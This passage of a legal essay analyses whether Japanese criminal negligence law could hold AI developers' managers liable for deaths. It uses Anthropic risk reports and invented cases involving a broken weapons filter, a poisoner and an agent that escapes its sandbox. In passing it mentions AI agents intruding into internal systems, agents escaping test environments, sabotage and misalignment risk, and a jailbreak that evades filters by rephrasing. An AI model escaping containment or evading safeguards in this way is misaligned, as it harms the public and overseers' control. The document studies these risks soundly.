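The seismologists gave the earthquake forecast a poor grade, C, for reliability, although the probability it gave was high. Anthropic's "very low" is a judgement of probability, so defence counsel who equated it with the C grade would be confusing probability with reliability.

The rating could also help the defence by recording what the accused believed before anything went wrong. In the TEPCO case, the High Court was willing to consider whether even the risk of a nuclear accident was tolerable by the standards of the time. A prosecutor would answer that rating a risk requires thinking about it. An executive who approved the rating could not claim, as the railway presidents could about the Amagasaki curve, that the danger had never come to their attention.

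A developer can consider a danger without recognising it as a realistic possibility. Anthropic called the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapon "very low but not negligible", and a prosecutor would no doubt stress "not negligible". But even a forecast that the High Court thought nobody could ignore fell short of showing a realistic possibility.

The prosecution would do better to look at what the rating depended on. Anthropic estimates the risk that remains after its safeguards, so a low rating for weapons depends on the filters working. If a manager knew the filters were not working, the rating would no longer support the manager's defence and would tend to show that the manager understood why the filters mattered.

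Anthropic's reasons for concentrating on biological weapons are also relevant to the eleven poisonings in Osaka. In February it wrote that a catastrophe with chemical weapons would probably take many smaller attacks, which would give people a chance to notice before the total harm became catastrophic. The company had therefore considered small chemical attacks, though mainly as a warning of something worse. A prosecutor could argue that the staff foresaw the kind of crime that took place. The defence would reply that the staff had described a type of attack without finding that one was likely.

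By raising its misalignment rating to "low" in August, Anthropic expressed less confidence in its own reassurance. Uncertainty helped TEPCO's executives because it weakened a warning. It would help executives less if they had relied on a reassurance, but it still would not amount to a finding of danger. An admission in Anthropic's April assessment of Claude Mythos Preview may matter more. The company disclosed errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security. It did not think they made that model significantly unsafe, but wrote that the same standard of rigour "would be insufficient for more capable future models". It has since built a somewhat more capable model for internal use. If that model caused a death, a prosecutor would ask what the company's managers had done since April to raise the standard.

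### Japanese official guidance

The TEPCO courts also considered whether others had acted on the forecast. AI companies have gone further than the other utilities did, as many have adopted similar thresholds in their safety frameworks. A defendant would therefore struggle to dismiss the risk of AI-assisted weapons as one company's unusual concern. However, sharing a threshold does not establish that a particular model has reached it.

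Japanese authorities have adopted far less. The AI Promotion Act, which parliament passed in May 2025, puts the national government in charge of AI policy and sets out the responsibilities of companies and others. It has no penalties for developers and no list of capabilities too dangerous to release. In its AI Guidelines for Business, last revised in March 2026, the government also asks companies to analyse the risks of their systems, design controls and keep improving them as problems appear, but compliance is voluntary.

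The fullest official discussion of liability is the *Guidance on the Interpretation and Application of Civil Liability* (2026), issued in April by Japan's economy ministry, METI. It covers claims for compensation, not prosecutions, and the ministry warns that courts may not follow it. None of its seven hypothetical cases is about weapons. In the one about AI agents, a customer-support system wrongly tells someone that an online course qualifies for a public subsidy. The ministry considers it too early to specify who is liable when agents cause harm, because international work on assessing agents' risks is still changing quickly.

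Civil negligence in Japan also combines foreseeability with a duty to avoid the harm, so the ministry's reasoning is useful by analogy. Whether a company followed the Guidelines does not settle whether it was negligent. But if a company analyses its risks as they recommend, sets up a system for doing so, and still encounters an unusual risk that was hard to foresee, the ministry thinks its efforts should count as "circumstances that work to deny the foreseeability of the risk". Reasonable measures against expected risks should likewise make a court less likely to find that the company breached its duty to avoid harm.

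This would help a developer if its analysts had looked for the harm and missed it. If they had found the risk and published it, the developer could no longer say that the harm was hard to foresee, and would have to rely on the measures it took.

The ministry says a developer of AI that merely supports human decisions is rarely liable for misuse if it has clearly explained the system's limits and important risks. Publishing known weaknesses can therefore help a developer in a civil case. But the developer may also need to build in safeguards if it can anticipate a high risk that users will infringe other people's rights. The ministry cites a 2001 Supreme Court decision against a company that leased out karaoke machines without checking that the customer had obtained, or at least applied for, a copyright licence. The company was liable because infringement was so likely. Very few users of an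 AI model want to make a poison, so the decision applies poorly to the Osaka case unless the developer had noticed a particular user trying to make one.

Civil courts also have ways of helping a claimant who lacks evidence. In a 1994 case about a barrage on the Nagara River, the Gifu District Court held that the defendant had to show first that the barrage was safe, because the defendant had the relevant materials. The ministry thinks courts should use such presumptions only exceptionally, but says they may be worth considering in AI cases where life is at stake and the developer holds the evidence. A claimant could then rely on METR's finding that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion. A prosecutor could not use the finding in this way, because the burden of proof in a criminal trial stays with the prosecution.

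Japanese official guidance thus describes careful practice, which a prosecutor could use, but it shows little sign that the authorities have accepted any developer's view of how likely a catastrophe is. A risk report therefore has less official backing than the earthquake forecast, which at least came from a government body.

### A company's doubts about its own report

An obvious objection to all these comparisons is that TEPCO's executives doubted someone else's forecast, whereas an AI developer writes its own assessment.

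This difference helps the prosecution. According to the Supreme Court of Japan, the High Court found it understandable that Muto did not think the forecast required immediate defences. An AI executive could hardly claim to have distrusted a report that the company's own experts wrote from its own data and that the executive approved. The lack of outside endorsement would also matter less, as it did in the Mitsubishi case, where only the company had the information.

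The defence has a good reply, because the courts judged TEPCO's 15.7-metre calculation by the quality of the forecast behind it, even though TEPCO had commissioned the calculation itself. A developer's estimates also depend on contested judgements about the outside world, such as how many groups want a biological weapon and how much an untrained person can achieve with advice. Anthropic wrote in February that its staff had no consensus about how likely the worst outcomes from automated research were. If the prosecution presents a report as the best evidence of what the company believed, it must also deal with the company's belief that the risk was low.

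A court could give different weight to different statements in the same report. Anthropic is the best source on whether its filters were running, and a defendant who had read that they were off would have no reason to doubt it. But Anthropic has no such advantage in predicting what terrorists will do. The prosecution could therefore rely on the company's account of its own failures while rejecting its view that they did not matter. The Supreme Court treated Mitsubishi's records in much the same way.

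### From the company to the person

People in a company can know of a risk that none of the accused knew about. JR West's division of duties protected its presidents, because they rarely dealt with individual curves in the track. The prosecution had to prove what each president could have foreseen in his own job.

Anthropic divides its duties in almost the opposite way. Under its July policy, specialists draft each risk report and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The draft and the criticisms then go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy. These two must approve the draft, and they make the final decision on whether the assessment is adequate and on any resulting plans to develop or release models. They then send the report, the criticisms and their decision to the board and the Trust. At least 200 employees receive the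 complete text.

A chief executive who signs off a report in this way would find it hard to use the railway presidents' defence. The criticisms could weaken the chief executive's position further. The doubts Muto heard from his staff made the danger look less certain, but colleagues who look for gaps in a report that rates a risk as low are more likely to give the chief executive reasons to think the risk is higher. The principle of trust would not protect a chief executive who had been warned in this way.

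However, a signature approving a report does not prove that the person who signed remembered a particular footnote, and the August report and its accompanying documents run to 186 pages. A report also covers events only up to a date that can be a month before publication, and the next one may not appear for another six months. If a filter failed in the meantime, engineers would probably be the first to know. A prosecutor would have to find the message or meeting in which each of the accused learned of the failure, as the prosecutors in the TEPCO case did with the meetings of June and July 2008.

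People at a developer can learn of a problem well before it is published. METR sent Anthropic a draft list of its disagreements on 25 March and published its review on 8 May. Anthropic closed a gap in its biological filters in April, and anyone at the company who heard about the gap that month knew of it about four months before the public did.

The people most at risk of conviction may rank below the chief executive. In the hub case, the two men convicted worked in Mitsubishi's quality assurance department and did not have the final say on recalls. At an AI company, the closest equivalents are the Responsible Scaling Officer and whoever runs the filters. A board member who only received the report would be harder to convict, unless the board had to approve the decision. Anthropic requires approval from both its board and the Trust if it justifies going ahead largely on the ground that its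 models add little to the risk other companies already create.

Most of the 200 employees who receive the full text would face little risk of conviction, because Article 211 punishes a failure to act only if the accused had a duty to act. Unlike the health official convicted in 2008, a recruiter or a chip engineer who reads about a faulty filter is not responsible for dealing with the danger.

Authors and reviewers are more likely to be witnesses. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) names four authors and two internal reviewers, so investigators would know whom to question first. Outsiders may also have seen more than the public. For its March 2026 review of a later report on sabotage, METR (2026) received five passages that Anthropic had removed from the published text. Like the gas company in the Sapporo case, METR could pass on a warning but had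 no power to act on it. Its staff could testify about what they told Anthropic and when.

### Conditional intent

The more a prosecutor proves an executive knew, the more the case may seem to involve intent rather than negligence. Japanese law recognises conditional intent (mihitsu no koi), in which a person does not want a result but realises that it may happen and accepts it. In 1948 the Supreme Court held that someone who suspects that goods are stolen and buys them anyway has the intent needed for the offence of buying stolen goods. A person who realises that a result may happen but does not accept it, usually because they trust that it won't, shows only what lawyers call conscious negligence.

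The distinction greatly affects the sentence. Murder carries a maximum penalty of death and a minimum of five years' imprisonment, which is the maximum for professional negligence.

Publishing a risk shows that the company's staff realised something might happen, but not that they accepted it. A developer that describes how its model could help a poisoner, installs filters to prevent this and reports when they fail is behaving like someone who wants to avoid deaths. Some Japanese scholars look instead at how probable the accused thought the result was. On that approach, a sincere rating of "very low" would also count against intent.

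A prosecutor could point out that Anthropic itself weighed the costs and benefits of its work. Its policy requires it to explain why the benefits of its models justify the risks, and in February it concluded that its work did "pass a societal cost-benefit test". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company was not broadly slowing development even after it raised its misalignment rating in August. A hostile reader would see this as a decision to accept some deaths for the sake of progress.

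That argument is too broad, because it would also apply to the managers of railways, hospitals and carmakers. They continue with work that they know will sometimes kill people, and nobody treats them as murderers when it does. Accepting a small risk across a whole activity is different from accepting that a person will die. In the Winny decision, the Supreme Court similarly refused to treat a programmer as an accomplice merely for accepting that some users might break the law.

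Evidence of conditional intent would have to relate much more directly to the deaths. Suppose the man in Osaka had repeatedly asked the model for help with a poison. Suppose also that a manager had read the conversations and believed he meant to kill, but left his account open to avoid losing a customer. If the manager had written that any deaths would be the customer's problem, a prosecutor could argue that the manager had accepted those deaths. No published risk report contains evidence like this.

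## Which precaution the known risk called for

A manager who knew of a danger is guilty of negligence only if they failed to take a specific step that the law required. The prosecution has to name that step first, because how clearly the manager had to foresee the harm depends on what the step was. In the 2025 commentary on the TEPCO decision, Maeda calls this a perfectly ordinary idea that the courts have applied more consciously since the JR West case.

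A duty to take an easy precaution may require very little foresight. In April 2018 a man fell asleep at the wheel of a Tesla on an expressway near Tokyo while its driver-assistance system was steering and controlling the speed. The system failed to detect vehicles that had stopped ahead after an earlier accident, and the car accelerated and killed a motorcyclist who was standing in the road. In 2020 the Yokohama District Court convicted the driver of negligent driving causing death, a separate offence from Article 211. *自動運転車による事故と刑事責任* (Imai 今井, 2021) recounts that the court accepted that an immediate accident was not especially likely when the man became too drowsy to watch the road, because the system was working. The court still held that he had to stop driving at once. It noted, in a passage quoted in *AIの利活用における刑法上の諸問題（2）* (Hihara 日原, 2022), that he could have pulled into one of several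 emergency bays or changed places with a passenger. Because stopping was easy, knowing in general terms that the system could fail was enough to require it.

In the Osaka case, a published warning that the model could help someone make a poison might likewise be enough to require the developer's staff to repair a broken filter, but far too weak to support a charge that they should never have released the model.

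### Maeda's four factors

Masahide Maeda thinks that courts decide how much care to demand by weighing four things together:

1. the value of the activity
2. the gravity of the harm it might cause
3. how foreseeable that harm is
4. how demanding a precaution society expects

Maeda describes this as a judgement of proportionality, or of which risks the law permits. The balance changes with public attitudes. In the early post-war decades, many Japanese scholars stressed the benefits of cars and economic growth, and thought a business needed to take only the minimum acceptable precautions. From the mid-1960s, after a series of pollution scandals, opinion shifted towards much heavier duties. Maeda argues that the theories kept the same structure throughout and only the public's expectations changed. An AI developer therefore cannot assume that a court in 2030 will require only the precautions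 people expect now.

The first factor helps an AI developer less than it helped TEPCO, because TEPCO had a legal duty to supply electricity and nobody has a legal duty to supply the latest AI model. Maeda also quotes Takuto Yasuda, one of the scholars who would permit no risk at all at a nuclear plant, as saying that the law cannot limit an operator's duties to those it can meet while staying profitable. The TEPCO decision is consistent with this, since the courts relied on the public's need for power, not on the company's earnings. A developer that pleaded lost revenue would therefore have a weaker argument than one whose customers included hospitals.

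### Six precautions, from light to heavy

A developer can repair a known gap, add a filter, limit access, remove dangerous training data, delay a release or withdraw a model, roughly in increasing order of burden. Events in 2026 show that most of these precautions are feasible.

Repairs can be very quick. Anthropic closed the route the contractors had used for unauthorised access on the day it learned of it, according to The Next Web. After the intrusions by its models, the company extended its monitoring to most other internal use of agents, as *Improving our alignment and security efforts* explains. It also began building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards. Managers who knew of such a gap and left it open could hardly argue that repairing it was too great a burden.

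A new filter also blocks some harmless requests. In June, researchers at Amazon found that they could get Fable 5 to reveal weaknesses in software by rephrasing a question. The Decoder reported that Anthropic trained a filter that blocks this technique more than 99 per cent of the time and passes the blocked requests to an older model, but that the filter also stops more innocent requests during everyday programming. Anthropic has also spent several weeks rewriting Fable 5's biology filter, with advice from experts inside and outside the company, to let through more harmless research, and checked that the new version would still generally block harmful requests. If the man in Osaka had got his answers because of a change like this, the court would have to weigh the benefit to legitimate biologists against the danger.

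Limiting access loses customers, but it can be highly effective. In March a leaked draft showed that Anthropic planned to offer its Mythos model first to organisations that defend computer systems, because it feared large-scale cyberattacks (Fortune, 2026). The US government later asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). A prosecutor in Osaka could fairly easily prove that such a limit would have worked, since a man with no scientific training would not have been a vetted partner.

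The effect of removing dangerous training data would be harder to prove. The prosecution would need evidence that a model trained without the material could not have given the same help, and the defence would argue that a model good at ordinary chemistry might have worked out the poison anyway. A developer also has to remove the material before training, so this precaution does not address a danger it discovers in a finished model.

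Such early precautions matter more for companies that let anyone download their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. When the Chinese developer Moonshot released Kimi K3 this way, Forkast pointed out that users could quickly remove its safeguards and run copies beyond anyone's control. Moonshot could not fix or withdraw those copies.

A company that delays a release can lose its lead over competitors. OpenAI slowed the release of Astra in August because of the model's possible cyber capabilities. Anthropic's decision not to release an internal model, which it calls Model 2, is weaker evidence that developers hold models back for safety. The company told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory versions that it does not intend to release. Mowshowitz can think of several good reasons for withholding Model 2, including that it may be too dangerous or specialised for internal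 work.

Anthropic also uses Model 2 heavily for programming, running agents and generating data, although the model has not had the full set of pre-release tests. Keeping the model from the public would not stop an agent from escaping Anthropic's own systems. A prosecutor in such a case would have to name a different precaution, such as better isolation from the internet.

### The June withdrawal

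The most burdensome precaution is to withdraw a model that customers already depend on. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Free Press Journal reported that the order took effect immediately and that Anthropic suspended both models worldwide. According to Bove (2026), Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 on 1 July after adding the new filter.

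A developer can switch off its best models almost at once and still have older ones to offer. That is a much smaller burden than closing a power station, perhaps for years, while workers build a seawall, so the defence could no longer argue that withdrawing the models is practically impossible.

The defence could argue that this withdrawal was unnecessary. Roytburg (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO pitch has a new problem*, reported that Anthropic considered the flaw minor and said that competing models could find the same software weaknesses without any trick. Dozens of security executives signed a letter calling this ability a normal feature of a model that writes secure code. One of them, Chris Wysopal, said that taking the models offline hurt defenders as well as attackers. A government may also order a withdrawal on security policy grounds even if no one was negligent. If the man in Osaka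 could have got the same instructions from a competitor's model, the prosecution would struggle to prove that withdrawing this one would have saved anyone.

The government lifted its order once Anthropic had strengthened its safeguards, which suggests that a prosecutor would rarely need to argue for permanent withdrawal. The prosecutor could charge managers with failing to repair the filter, or with failing to suspend the model for the few weeks the repair would take. Either charge would require less foresight than the shutdown the prosecution demanded of TEPCO.

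Prosecutors can also bring an alternative charge in case the main one fails. In the Tesla case, their main charge was that the driver should have stopped when he first felt sleepy. The court thought that was too early but convicted him on an alternative charge that he should have stopped a few minutes later. In an AI case, the main charge could be that the developer should have delayed the release, and the alternative that it should have repaired the filter, provided prosecutors had evidence that the repair would have worked.

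### A safety framework as the standard of care

Courts can use a statute to decide which precaution a defendant should have taken, as they did in the hotel fire cases. Hihara gives the newer example of Japan's amended Road Traffic Act, which allows driverless cars and lists the duties of the people who supervise them. Nobody is legally "driving" such a car, so prosecutors would charge a careless supervisor under Article 211 or with ordinary negligence, and the court could use the listed duties to decide what care the supervisor owed.

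No Japanese statute contains such a list for developers of AI models. *AI技術を巡る刑法的問題の概説と解決の試み* (Nezu 根津, 2021) sets out the argument that without adequate guidelines a court cannot identify a clear fault, and so should not blame anyone. But Nezu would still allow punishing people whose programming was plainly careless by the standards of its time.

A prosecutor would probably use the developer's safety framework as evidence of those standards. OpenAI, for example, has promised not to release a High model without adequate safeguards, so it could not easily argue that the precaution was impractical or that nobody there had thought of it.

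Earlier cases differ on how much a company's own rules prove. In the Morinaga case, the head office had already decided that the factory should order a guaranteed grade of the chemical, which helped to show that this precaution could reasonably be expected. Under JR West's rule, the Amagasaki curve qualified for an automatic train stop, but the Supreme Court still found no duty to install one there. The difference may be that Morinaga's decision dealt directly with the purchase that went wrong, whereas JR West's rule did not measure how dangerous a curve was. An AI developer's framework that required a specific filter on a specific model would be closer to Morinaga's decision.

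Letting the framework set the legal standard would still be risky. Companies sometimes promise more than the law requires, and breaking such a promise isn't necessarily a crime. They can also rewrite their frameworks, as Anthropic did with its threshold for new types of weapon. If the framework were the standard, a developer could lower its own legal duties that way. A court would also have to decide what a word like "adequate" means.

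Common practice would be a firmer basis for requiring a precaution, since the Supreme Court compared JR West with other railways. After the June order, Anthropic proposed a shared industry framework for judging the severity of jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting past a model's safeguards. If most developers adopted such a framework and agreed to fix the worst jailbreaks within a set time, a company that ignored one of them would look careless by comparison. Until then, a developer's safety framework is better evidence that a precaution was practicable than that the law required it.

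### Imai's expected-loss method

Takeyoshi Imai, a criminal-law scholar, has proposed a way to work out how much precaution is enough. He set it out in a written answer to a working group on self-driving cars at Japan's Digital Agency. The chair had pointed out that software developers cannot foresee the exact circumstances of an accident their software may later cause, and asked how negligence law should deal with this.

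Imai starts from the view that criminal law exists to give people an incentive to prevent harm. When writing the software, the programmers should use the available data to list the types of accident peculiar to self-driving cars and estimate the probability of each. They should then put a figure on the loss from the injuries and multiply:

*expected loss = probability of the accident × loss it would cause*

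They have a duty to build in measures sufficient to prevent that expected loss. If they do, they are not negligent, even if one of the cars injures someone years later.

The 2021 article adds that people should keep taking precautions as long as each one costs less than the expected loss it removes. Imai would impose the duty only on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply, which for faulty software is the person who writes it. If that person took as much care as the technology of the time allowed, there would be no negligence in civil law and therefore none in criminal law. Imai reads the Mitsubishi decision the same way, because the accused could have started a recall at little extra cost. But the emphasis on cost is Imai's, since the Supreme Court's own reasons were the strength of the suspicion, the danger to the public and the company's control of the information.

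Imai illustrates the method with a road on which the programmers expect a 5 per cent probability of injury and build in safety measures suited to that risk. By the time the cars are in use, the probability has risen to 15 per cent, and someone is hurt.

To add invented figures, suppose an injury causes a loss of 100 million yen. The expected loss was 5 million yen when the programmers wrote the software, and it is now 15 million. A modification that costs 10 million yen and prevents every such accident would not have been worth making at first, but it is now. Imai says the programmers were not negligent when they wrote the software, because their measures matched the danger as it appeared then. But if they later learned that the danger had grown, and could easily have modified the program, they might be negligent for not doing so.

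This later duty would be demanding for a company that runs its models on its own computers, because it can change a filter for every user at once. Suppose a developer releases a model in March with a filter that stops almost all requests about poisons, and learns in May of a trick that defeats it. The developer may have been careful in March, but leaving the filter unrepaired in June would be hard to defend. A developer may be unable to modify a model that people have already downloaded, so the court would look more closely at the original decision to release it.

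Under Imai's method, a documented risk assessment can therefore clear the people who made it, if they acted on it. The defence in the Osaka case could use the developer's report as evidence if the report described how the model might help a poisoner, estimated the danger reasonably and set out proportionate safeguards. The report would not help a manager who knew that the safeguards were switched off. It also would not help much with a danger the staff had left out, unless they could show that they had no reason to include it based on the data available to them. Anthropic left its contractor platforms out of its February report, although the setting that disabled the filters was in its own systems.

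People who estimate a 5 per cent probability of injury have foreseen that someone may be hurt, so it is odd for Imai to write that programmers who have taken the right measures could not have foreseen the expected loss. It makes more sense to say, in Maeda's terms, that the law permitted the remaining risk. The practical result is the same, though no court has adopted Imai's method in an AI case.

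### The passengers in the back of the truck

The chair also asked Imai about a 1989 Supreme Court decision that seems to require much less foresight. A man drove a small truck at more than twice the speed limit, lost control and hit a signal post. Two people who had climbed into the back without permission were killed. The Court upheld his conviction for their deaths. It held that it did not matter whether he knew they were there, because he could have recognised that such reckless driving might cause an accident that killed or injured someone.

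If a court applied this reasoning to the road in Imai's example, it might convict the programmers because they knew that someone might be hurt there, however sensible their precautions were. Imai accepts that the decision could lead to this result, which he thinks would be wrong. He traces the reasoning to an old doctrine, *versari in re illicita*, under which people who do something unlawful are responsible for all the consequences. Modern criminal law instead requires fault for each act. Scholars have criticised the decision on this ground for more than thirty years, and Imai would reject it before recognising any later duty to modify a program.

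A court could probably follow the 1989 decision and still acquit careful programmers. The truck driver in that case was already driving dangerously, and the dispute was over whether not knowing about two passengers excused him. So the Court did not have to decide how much care is enough when someone is doing useful work and has taken precautions. Maeda's factors and Imai's calculation address that question.

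The decision does weaken the defence's argument in Osaka that the developer's staff had not foreseen these particular victims. Courts still describe the harm in fairly general terms. Hihara quotes a passage from the Supreme Court's 2016 decision on a spa explosion in Shibuya, Tokyo, under which an unusual chain of events can be foreseeable if each link was foreseeable when described somewhat abstractly. The defence would do better to argue that the filters were a reasonable response to the danger than that nobody could have predicted who would die.

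### Catastrophes that nobody can put a number on

Car accidents happen often enough for engineers to estimate their likelihood. Nobody has comparable data on AI-assisted mass killings, and developers are becoming less confident in their own tests. Axios reported that Anthropic wrote it was less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in earlier assessments, because its most concrete tests no longer register improvements in its models.

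The uncertainty can make Imai's calculation almost useless. Suppose that a new type of weapon would kill a million people. Anthropic's range for such weapons is from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, so the expected loss would be between 50 and 20,000 deaths per decade. A precaution that seems obviously necessary to prevent 20,000 expected deaths might seem excessive for 50.

A large enough loss also makes even a tiny probability seem to justify very heavy precautions, and the TEPCO courts did not reason that way. Imai's method is therefore more useful to the defence than to the prosecution. Staff who had followed it would have a good argument that they were careful, but a prosecutor could not win a conviction just by multiplying a doubtful probability by millions of deaths.

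The exact probability matters much less when the precaution is easy to take. If an engineer could repair a filter in a day, every estimate in Anthropic's range would justify the repair, and the prosecution would not need to prove which one was right. It would still have to show that the accused knew or should have known of the fault, and that the repair would have prevented the deaths. If the charge was instead that the developer should have delayed or withdrawn the model, a dispute about probability could decide the case, and the wide range of estimates would help the defence.

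## Three worked cases

The three invented cases below apply the four questions from the TEPCO and JR West decisions: how specific the warning was, how much weight it carried, who knew of it and which precaution it called for. All three assume that people have died in Japan and that the accused are in the country and can be tried. No Japanese court has tried a similar case, so the predictions are arguments by analogy.

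### Case A: an AI agent disables hospitals in Osaka

In May 2026 a developer tests how well its newest agent can break into computers. The engineers believe the test environment is sealed, but it has an unnoticed internet connection. The agent mistakes a group of Osaka hospitals for part of the exercise and disables their computers for nine hours. Doctors cannot see records or drug doses, and six patients die.

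Prosecutors charge the chief executive and the head of research, who knew nothing about how the engineers had set up the test. Both had signed public statements that AI might cause human extinction, and neither had seen a more specific warning.

The prosecution's best argument would start from what the executives knew about their own business and use those statements only as background. They were building an agent that could hack, and everyone knows that hospitals depend on computers. The prosecution would also argue that the executives should have taken an easy precaution, such as telling the engineers to check for internet connections before each test. If that check takes an afternoon, very little foresight should be enough to require it.

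The prosecution would also describe the accident in general terms, saying that an agent built to break into computers broke into some that people's lives depended on. The defence would add the unnoticed connection, the agent's mistake about what was real and its choice of hospitals, to make the whole chain look like a freak event. The accused need only have been able to foresee the basic part of the chain, but it isn't settled how much detail that includes. Kai's (甲斐) *爆発死傷事故と過失責任*, an article prompted by the Supreme Court's 2016 decision on the Shibuya spa explosion, calls this an important and difficult problem.

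The defence would rely on the JR West decision, arguing that knowing agents can hack is like knowing speeding trains can derail, and that neither executive had a reason to single out this test. It would also argue that, under the principle of trust, the executives could expect the engineers to seal the environment properly.

The court would probably acquit both executives, because nothing they had read or signed concerned this agent, its test environment or an attack on a hospital. The low cost of the precaution would not be enough to justify a conviction, as the acquittal of JR West's safety director shows.

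If the same accident happened in September 2026, the result would be much less certain. By then OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment, and Anthropic had responded within two days by checking its own tests. The defence would compare the escape to the Hokkaido derailment, but no railway had responded to the derailment by fitting its curves with automatic stops that check a train's speed.

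An engineer who had seen the agent contacting outside computers in an earlier test would face a greater risk of conviction than either executive. The defence might then contest causation, since the hospitals could perhaps have saved some of the patients by transferring them or using paper records.

Oseki's (大関, 2023) study of causation in Japanese criminal law, *危険の現実化論の沿革と判断構造（3・完）*, discusses a 2013 Kochi District Court decision that would help the prosecution. A man punched someone several times in a restaurant, and the victim died of bleeding in the head about a week later. Treatment might have saved him, but the police, an ambulance crew and his friends did not take him to hospital, and he did not go himself. The court found that none of them had behaved abnormally in the circumstances and attributed the death to the punches.

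On that reasoning, understandable mistakes by hospital staff during the outage would not break the link to the engineer's carelessness, but a hospital's refusal to switch on a working backup might. Oseki gives the comparable example of a surgeon who is ready to perform a life-saving operation but deliberately does not.

Some of the six may already have been dying. Oseki argues that shortening a life even slightly counts as causing death, so their illness would be no defence in principle. The prosecution would still have to prove that the outage had shortened each life, which could be very hard for patients in intensive care.

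Case A involves no criminal user. The defence might argue that the agent's attack was an independent act, as a human hacker's would be. A court could instead treat the agent as a dangerous machine that its operators had failed to contain, but no Japanese court has decided this question.

### Case B: a poisoner uses a channel without a filter

Case B fills in the facts of the Osaka poisoning. On 1 March a developer publishes a risk report in which its staff disclose that one old interface, which some business customers still use, bypasses the filter on questions about poisons. They estimate that the repair will take two weeks and rate the risk as low. The manager in charge of the filters, who wrote the passage, puts other work first.

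On 25 May a man with no scientific training uses this channel to get instructions for making a poison, and on 1 June he kills eleven people. Prosecutors charge the manager and the chief executive, who read and approved the report.

The prosecution could prove most of its case from the report. The staff had identified the model, the channel, the missing safeguard and the kind of harm possible. They were describing the company's own systems, so there was no scientific dispute about whether the safeguard was missing. The facts resemble the Sapporo case, where an inspection had found the rusted flues and the remedy was clear. They also fit the later duty to modify a program that Imai described to the Digital Agency (デジタル庁, 2024).

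Although the defence would point to the "low" rating, a fairly low risk may be enough to require a precaution as light as a two-week repair. Publishing the gap had also made it easier for a poisoner to find, which was a reason to repair it sooner.

The dates matter more than the rating. If work had started when the report came out, the filter would have been running by 15 March, ten weeks before the man used the channel. If he had instead got his instructions on 10 March, the filter would have come too late. The prosecution would then have to argue that the manager should have closed the channel at once, and the court would weigh the disruption to customers who relied on it.

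The defence's best legal argument is that the murderer caused the deaths. The court would apply the causation test from the Mitsubishi case. Adachi's (安達) *危険の現実化論における判断対象・判断資料* traces that test to a 1988 Supreme Court decision. Oseki writes that a third party's deliberate act will usually break the causal link.

Suppose a careless driver knocks down a pedestrian and leaves them lying in the road. If a second driver runs them over without noticing, courts tend to hold the first driver responsible for the death. Oseki thinks a court might not hold the first driver responsible if the second driver ran the pedestrian over on purpose, because the first driver had only given a killer an opportunity. The manager's lawyers would likewise argue that the unfiltered channel only gave a killer an opportunity.

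They could also cite a January 2019 Tokyo High Court decision discussed in a case note by Kameda (亀田, 2020), *入会地内で行われた野焼作業において*. Three workers burned to death during a controlled burn of common land after lighting fires in a way about as dangerous as lighting them from inside the field. The court acquitted the two people who had planned the burn. But those workers endangered themselves, whereas the filter in Case B was meant to stop people from endangering others.

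Oseki does not think a deliberate act always breaks the link, and cites a 1948 Supreme Court decision about a seller who passed off diluted fuel alcohol as a substitute for sake. One buyer went blind and sold some to someone else, who died. The defence argued that the buyer had also known the drink might be harmful. The Court still held the seller responsible for the death, because it was predictable that a buyer would pass the drink on. The decision helps the prosecution in Case B only to a limited extent, since the buyer had drunk the alcohol too and wasn't trying to kill anyone.

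A 2001 fire in Tokyo's Kabukicho district is a better comparison. It killed 44 of the 47 people on the upper floors of a narrow building with a single staircase, according to Sekizawa (関澤), in *新宿区歌舞伎町ビル火災*. Police concluded that it was arson but never arrested the arsonist. They also found that gas from the fire would have taken at least 20 minutes longer to reach the rooms if the fire doors had been able to close. The six people accused of negligence were executives of the building's owner and tenants of the building. The Tokyo District Court convicted five of them in 2008. If the police were right about the arson, the court convicted these five even though someone had set the fire deliberately.

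One weakness of the comparison is that fire law required working doors, while no Japanese statute requires a filter on an AI model. Case B is stronger than the fire case in another respect, because the filter exists largely to stop poisoners, whereas a fire door protects people however a fire starts.

A partial precaution would not help the manager much. In a 2017 Tokyo High Court case that Oseki describes, a driver knocked someone down, then stood beside the victim in the road and waved both arms to warn traffic. Another car hit and killed the victim. The court held the first driver responsible because waving had reduced the danger only a little and left the victim lying in a busy road. If the manager had left the channel open but added a rule against asking about poisons, a court could reason the same way.

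The defence might have a stronger argument on the facts than on the law. It could argue that the man would have found the same instructions in a book or through a competitor's model, so repairing the filter would have saved nobody. The prosecution would have to rule this out beyond reasonable doubt, and the man's computer might show whether he had another source. This argument would be weak if he had tried the filtered channel and two other companies' models and failed to get the instructions, but the court would probably acquit if police found a manual containing them on his desk.

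If the prosecution can prove that the repair would have stopped him, the court would probably convict the manager. The chief executive's position depends on what happened after 1 March. A chief executive who had ordered the repair and heard that it was on schedule could invoke the principle of trust, but one who had agreed to postpone it would be almost as likely to be convicted as the manager.

A charge of assisting murder would fail against both, for the reasons the Supreme Court of Japan (2011) gave in the Winny case.

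Even the negligence charge is uncertain, because no Japanese court has decided whether a developer's staff can be guilty under Article 211 when a user commits murder. A court that gave most weight to the murderer's free choice could acquit on that ground alone. The limits of developers' criminal responsibility are also in question in the United States. *Florida Weighs Criminal Liability For Developers* (Ramsden, 2026) reports that Florida's attorney general has opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI.

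### Case C: a 1 in 10,000 chance of 5,000 deaths

Electricity companies in western Japan use an AI model to balance supply and demand, and hospitals use it to check prescriptions. In its risk report, the developer describes a fault that could make the model give the same wrong instruction in many control rooms at once and cause a long midwinter blackout. It estimates that such a blackout has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening in any year and would kill about 5,000 people. Some outside experts think the fault could never spread that far, and others think the estimate is too low. The only effective precaution is to withdraw the model. The developer's chief executive reads the report and keeps the model running, and the blackout happens the following winter.

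The expected number of deaths is easy to work out:

*1/10,000 a year × 5,000 deaths = 0.5 deaths a year*

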